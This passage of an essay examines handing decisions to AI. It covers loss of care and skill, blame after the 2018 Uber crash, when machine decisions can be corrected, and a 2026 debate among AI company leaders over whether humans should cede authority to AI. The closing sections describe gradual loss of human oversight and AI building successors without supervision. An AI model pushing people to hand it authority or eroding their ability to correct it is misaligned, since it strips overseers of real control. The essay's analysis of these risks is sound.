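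Rousse proposes judging a system by whether it supports this kind of practice or removes the occasions for it. An agent that asked the tenants what bothered them most and explained what they would risk would do better than one that just sent the letter. He also admits that care in his sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too, so preserving care wouldn't be enough to make people's decisions good.

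His argument is plausible, but he offers little evidence that the loss will happen. There is some evidence that people lose *skills*. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, and it gives no evidence that the doctors cared less about their patients. People didn't stop caring about clean clothes when they stopped washing them by hand. The tenants might spend the evenings they saved on something that mattered more to them than ventilation.

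The risk seems greatest when making the decision is part of a relationship. A father who lets software choose the fastest route to school loses little. If he lets it decide what to say to his daughter after she has been bullied, she may get excellent advice, but he will know her less well and be less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

### Who answers for mistakes?

In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator supervising the car had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors didn't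 charge Uber.

She failed in her duty to watch the road, but the people who chose the software's categories arguably made the more important decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls her kind of position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame as a car's bumper absorbs a collision. A person who only watches a system that usually works is poorly prepared to take over at the last second, so keeping someone in that role can protect the company more than the public.

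The car couldn't have answered for the death either. Schrier, discussing Smith, points out that being accountable for a decision requires some stake in its outcome, and a car has none. Smith wanted people who use reckoning systems to take responsibility for every registration scheme, inference step and piece of data. Taken literally, this is impossible with a network of billions of weights. But an airline answers for its pilots without knowing how their brains produce each decision. A company could likewise answer for what its system does without being able to explain each step, and could lose the right to run it if the errors continue.

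Which decision-maker is better can depend on who is accountable for errors. Suppose an office has two ways of deciding 10,000 valid benefit claims.

| | Officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Share put right on appeal | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 100 | 150 |

The program makes far fewer mistakes than the officials, but it leaves more people without their money because nobody can explain a refusal or has the authority to reverse it. The remedy might be a better appeals process rather than a return to the officials. Correcting half of the program's mistakes would leave 100, and correcting 80% would leave 40.

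The table's comparison depends on everyone agreeing which refusals are wrong. If people disagree about whether a grandmother who is raising a child should count as a parent, there is no error rate to compare until somebody decides. So a sensible rule would let machines make decisions when people agree on what a mistake is, can detect one, and can correct it or stop the system before it does much more harm. People would still decide what counts as a mistake, and they would also decide cases in which someone is owed a hearing, like the custody case.

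City driving fits the first part of this rule fairly well, since hardly anyone disputes that a crash is bad, and regulators can withdraw a permit. Deaths can't be reversed, but that is also true when people drive. Sentencing fits much less well. A program might predict who will reoffend, but people disagree about how much, if at all, punishment should depend on the risk of reoffending. Applying the rule often means splitting a single decision, so that a machine makes the prediction and people decide what to do about it.

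### Completing a task or governing a society

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how far people should go in handing decisions to machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer, it makes little sense for people to keep driving, and that the same should hold when AI is better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

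Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. Amodei had said elsewhere that in many cases it would be right for people to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

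Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought AI that completes such tasks could save lives, though it might have to slow down or stop where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its own successors without enough supervision. He argued that government should stay subject to democratic processes, just as the speed of an autocracy wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

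Most of those remarks are compatible with the distinction, because a life-critical decision can be a task. The one that fits badly is from a 2024 essay, in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. He suggested that the AI's standards could derive from human values, but deciding who deserves what is a large part of governing, regardless of who supplied the values.

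The distinction is right in principle, and it also shows why an argument about cars doesn't extend to everything else. People already agree that crashes are bad, so statistics can show that a car is safer. Statistics couldn't show in the same way that an AI system had shared out a country's wealth more fairly, because people disagree about what is fair.

It is harder to apply over time, since governing consists largely of tasks. A city council might let AI check housing applications, then rank them, then forecast demand, and finally draft the rules for who comes first. Each step could be an improvement, and the councillors would still vote on the rules every year. But if the officers who understood the system had retired and nobody had learned to do their work, the councillors would still have the legal power to decide but much less ability to use it, because they could only guess what was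 wrong with a draft.
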